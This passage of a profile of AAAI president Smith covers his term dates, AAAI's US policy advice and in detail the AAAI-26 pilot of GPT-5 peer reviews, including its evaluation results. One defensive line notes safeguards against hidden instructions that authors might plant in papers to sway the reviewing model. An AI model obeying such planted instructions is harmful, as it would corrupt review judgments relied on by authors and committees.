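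Smith does not appear to have signed any other public statement on AI risk. He is not among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute printed with the pause letter. That list covers only a small fraction of the signatures, but it includes Selman, identified as a past president of AAAI. The institute would probably have wanted to feature the President-Elect too. Nor is Smith among the names displayed with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Selman signed that statement, as did Eric Horvitz and Alan Mackworth, two other former AAAI presidents who had signed the AAAI letter. Smith's absence is weak evidence about his opinions, since people decline to sign statements for many reasons or never see them.

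### When he became president

AAAI announced in 2022 that Smith would become President-Elect that July for two years, which would have made him president in July 2024. Carnegie Mellon University also gave 2024 as the year, and the 2023 letter has the dates "2024-2026" beside his name. These were all forecasts, and AAAI's later list of past presidents gives Rossi's term as 2022 to 2025, ending one calendar year later than planned.

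The handover most likely took place at the end of AAAI's annual meeting in late February or early March 2025. Under the bylaws, new officers start when that meeting ends, and the meeting takes place during the annual conference. AIhub, a website that covers AI research, reported from the 2025 conference between late February and early March. The bylaws also keep an officer in place until a successor takes over, so Rossi could remain president after July 2024.

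The bylaws are not conclusive on their own, because AAAI did not keep to that timetable in 2022. It installed Smith and the new councilors at a Council meeting in July, about four months after that year's conference. But other evidence also points to early 2025. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, published in December 2025, describes Rossi as the "outgoing" president in connection with a report that AAAI published in March 2025. It also calls her a past president when introducing her as moderator of a later video discussion. AAAI's Meredith Ellison told Naylor, a company that produces publications for associations, that Rossi had led the report during her term as president.

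AAAI's lists show that the delay affected councilors as well as Smith and Rossi, though they include no reason for it. No group of councilors finished its term in 2024, and the next group finished in 2025. The four councilors who won three-year terms in July 2022 were due to leave in 2025, but AAAI later listed them as serving "through 2026".

Two years from early 2025, Smith's presidency would end at the 2027 annual meeting. AAAI lists Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford as President-Elect.

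## AAAI president since 2025: decisions and public statements

Smith took over as president in early 2025, later than planned. Under AAAI's bylaws, the president is the society's principal executive officer. He supervises its business, chairs meetings of the members and the Executive Council, and can appoint and dismiss committee chairs. With the agreement of the other officers, he can set up committees to study an issue.

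The Council makes the final decisions by majority vote, and two-thirds of its members can remove a president for cause. AAAI's decisions since early 2025 are therefore not Smith's alone, even though he chairs the meetings.

AAAI is a tax-exempt charity, which limits its lobbying but still allows it to advise governments. It did so soon after the date when Smith probably took over as president.

### Advice on US policy

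In early 2025 the US government asked for suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. AAAI's unsigned *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025) mentions a Turing Award from "just this past week", which dates the text to about the second week of March. Smith was probably president by then, but others may have written the response, and work on it may have begun under Francesca Rossi.

AAAI asked first for more federal money for fundamental research. It pointed out that the neural networks of the 1980s performed poorly until computer hardware caught up years later, and argued that the government should therefore fund many approaches, "not just the most prominent or popular". AAAI also wanted graduate fellowships, partnerships between universities and companies, and support for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data.

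On safety, the response recommended more funding and 10 percent annual staff growth for the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It said the institute should test systems and issue guidelines without making the requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". It also called for regular international meetings of experts and for incentives to release AI advances and data sets openly, but did not discuss whether open release could be a risk. Like the 2023 letter Smith signed, the response favoured research and standards, and it proposed no limit on building more powerful models.

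In the same month, six computing organisations urged Congress to reject major cuts to research funding. The Association for Computing Machinery signed the Computing Research Association's *Six Leading Computing Organizations Call on Congress to Protect the Nation’s Research* (2025), but AAAI did not. AAAI's absence does not suggest disagreement, since it was making its own case for research funding at the time.

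### The report on the future of AI research

In March 2025, AAAI published a long report on where AI research is heading. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), Rossi chaired the report's panel and announced the report at that year's conference. She chose 24 researchers, who worked on 17 topics from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The topics included ethics and safety, the role of universities, and artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks). The panel also surveyed the AAAI community and received 475 responses, about two-thirds from academics.

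Smith is not listed among the report's panel members or its 15 additional contributors, so its conclusions are not evidence of his views. Michael Wooldridge, now President-Elect, was a panel member. According to one chapter, which concerns Smith's kind of work, formal reasoning methods, including constraint solvers, remain important for planning and allocating resources, although generative AI now attracts more attention.

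Rossi also moderated a follow-up video discussion on problems such as authors using AI to disguise duplicate papers (Lucy Smith, 2026, *AAAI presidential panel AI and scientific integrity*).

### The AI review pilot

In her introduction to the report, Rossi warned that the growing number of AI papers was straining peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a conference accepts it. On May 16, 2025, AAAI (2025) announced that it would try using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in reviewing for its 2026 conference. The models would write one extra review of each paper in the first round and later summarise the reviewers' discussions for senior committee members. AAAI promised four safeguards:

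- No human reviewer would lose their place to an AI system.
- The models would not make decisions to accept or reject papers.
- They would not give papers scores or ratings.
- Human experts would review everything the models wrote.

In the announcement, Smith called the pilot "a careful, measured approach" and said that AAAI was exploring how the models could add to the judgment of human reviewers without replacing it. He also called scientific integrity and data privacy "non-negotiable priorities" and said the programme had several layers of protection for them.

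These remarks show that Smith publicly backed the pilot, but not that he devised it. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon researcher and AAAI councilor, who also arranged sponsorship from OpenAI. AAAI's Executive Council, its conference and ethics committees, and the conference's program committee helped oversee the project. Smith is not one of the paper's 13 authors.

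The pressure on reviewers grew after the announcement. Submissions rose from 15,532 for the 2025 conference to 30,948 for 2026, according to AAAI's opening slides (2026). The organisers had to recruit more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Biswas and colleagues warned that such growth leaves reviewers with more papers and less time, and forces conferences to accept less experienced reviewers.

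### How the system reviewed a paper

The system used GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable available model at the time. A separate program first converted each paper into structured text, because in early tests GPT-5 had misread equations and tables when it worked only from the PDF. The model then examined the paper in five stages:

1. **Story:** what problem the paper addresses, and whether the evidence supports its main claim.
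2. **Presentation:** whether a researcher could follow the writing.
3. **Evaluations:** whether the experiments, comparisons and statistics are adequate.
4. **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs and algorithms are right.
5. **Significance:** how the work compares with earlier published research.

The model could run code in the third and fourth stages and search the web in the fifth. It combined its findings into a draft review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. In less than a day, the system reviewed all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost, which was under $1 per paper.

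Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first round. Human reviewers could see the AI review only after submitting their own, which kept it from influencing their first opinion. Papers that passed the first round received more human reviews, and their authors could reply to all the reviews before the committee decided.

The fourth safeguard was weaker in practice than the announcement suggested. The team manually inspected output from an initial batch of 30 percent of the papers. Once all the reviews were ready, a second OpenAI model screened them for problems such as offensive language, bias and clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. Senior committee members could then read the reviews of the papers they handled, and AAAI made them responsible for excluding harmful content. Biswas and colleagues do not say that experts checked every review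 before release.

### What authors and reviewers thought

The team asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews written by humans and by AI. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025) describes the survey as anonymous, optional and unpaid, with no effect on decisions about papers. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to +2. The team received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones.

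The AI reviews did better on six of nine measures. The table shows the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages that Biswas and colleagues reported.

| Measure | Better reviews | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | AI | 0.49 |
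| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review | Human | 0.22 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

These averages combine ratings from authors and committee members. Committee members supplied 71 percent of the responses about AI reviews, while authors supplied 65 percent of those about human reviews. If authors are generally harsher, combining the groups makes the AI reviews look better than they were. The team also compared the ratings within each group and found larger differences among authors than among committee members.

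Some authors filled in the survey just after learning their paper had failed in the first round, and they may have resented the human reviewers who scored it. Resentment cannot explain the whole result, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough. A more serious problem is that people chose whether to respond. About 70,000 authors submitted papers, but the team received only 575 author responses about AI reviews.

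Overall, 53.9 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 percent did not. Among committee members, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8 percent said it had changed their view of the paper. Because every paper in the pilot received an AI review, the team had no comparison group to show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

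### A test with planted errors

Biswas and colleagues also tested how many known faults the system could find. They took 120 papers from the 2025 conference and used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, to insert faults of the five kinds the system was designed to catch. This produced 783 altered papers, each with one inserted fault. They used another model to check whether each review had identified the fault.

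The full system found 63.9 percent of the faults, compared with 42.9 percent for GPT-5 given a single instruction to review the paper. The system did best on correctness, where it found 76.4 percent, and worst on significance, where it found 44.8 percent. The stage for significance had found 53.3 percent of those faults, so the system lost some when it wrote the final review.

The test is good evidence that several focused stages work better than one general request. No human reviewers took part, so it can't show how the system compares with them. The test counted only the faults the system missed, so a review could score well while making many false complaints. The planted faults may be easier to spot than the subtle mistakes researchers make.

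Invented references, a common fault of language models, were rare. The team checked 1,356 citations in 100 AI reviews and found one error, a real paper attributed to the wrong publication venue.

### Objections and replies

In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. They also objected to nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of specialised fields. Biswas and colleagues consider the length easy to fix, but say that ranking problems by importance needs more research.

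Other objections would still apply even if the reviews improved. Respondents feared that AI reviews could mislead the people making decisions, that authors would tailor their papers to the software, and that researchers would gradually lose the skill of reviewing. Many thought that using AI at all undermined the trust and human effort that peer review depends on.

In AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, the organisers replied to several concerns:

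- **Confidentiality:** OpenAI had agreed not to store the papers or train models on them.
- **Errors:** Authors could rebut the AI review. It would not change, but human reviewers would read the rebuttal.
- **Manipulation:** The system had safeguards against hidden instructions that authors might put in a paper to influence the model.
- **Bias:** Senior committee members would look for biased statements in AI reviews, as they do in human ones.
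- **Responsibility:** Humans made all the decisions and were accountable for them.

The reply on bias is the least convincing. A senior committee member sees only a small share of the papers, and might not notice if a model's reviews were slightly harsher on one topic or style of English across thousands of papers. The replies also don't address the loss of reviewing skill. Keeping human reviewers helps with that, but only if they still do the reviewing themselves.

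Some reviewers already use AI privately. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported that the International Conference on Machine Learning had rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of its submissions, because 506 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on AI. AAAI labels its AI reviews, so authors know which review came from a model, but this does not stop human reviewers from using a chatbot to write the other reviews.

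### The Singapore conference and the panel on AI's future

AAAI held its 40th annual conference, the first outside North America, at the Singapore EXPO from January 20 to 27, 2026. More than 10,000 people attended, although the program chairs, Chad Jenkins and Matt Taylor, had worried that the distance would reduce submissions and lose AAAI money. The main track accepted about 17.5 percent of submissions.

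In *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, Jenkins and Taylor (2026) described email volume as one of their hardest problems, because authors asked the same questions thousands of times. The organisers rejected 156 papers as duplicate submissions after comparing titles and abstracts, running an AI check and having three people verify each case. Jenkins and Taylor concluded that a conference this large needs a permanent professional organisation as well as volunteers.

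On January 23, Smith moderated an hour-long panel called "The Future of AI". The panellists were four former AAAI presidents: Raj Reddy, Eric Horvitz, Manuela Veloso and Bart Selman. AAAI's programme (2025) set out four subjects for discussion:

- important new applications of AI;
- current technical challenges;
- the eventual prospects for achieving artificial general intelligence;
- potential risks from AI, and solutions to them.

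The programme's unsigned introduction mentions both "expectations and hype" about general intelligence and public concern about harmful consequences. It was written before the event, so it does not show how Smith or the panellists answered the questions. Concern about extreme risks was represented on the panel, since Horvitz and Selman had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. As moderator, Smith could raise the subject without taking a position himself.

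Little of what he has said as president appears to be in print, apart from his two remarks about the review pilot. Both are about how a conference should use AI, so they don't show what he thinks about the pace of AI development or the chance of losing control of advanced systems.

### Late 2026 and the succession

Smith is still president in late 2026. The bylaws suggest that he will hand over to Wooldridge at the next annual conference, in Montréal in February 2027, but AAAI's list of officers gives no end date for his term. As Past President, Smith would chair the Strategic Planning Board, which is responsible for the society's long-range plans.
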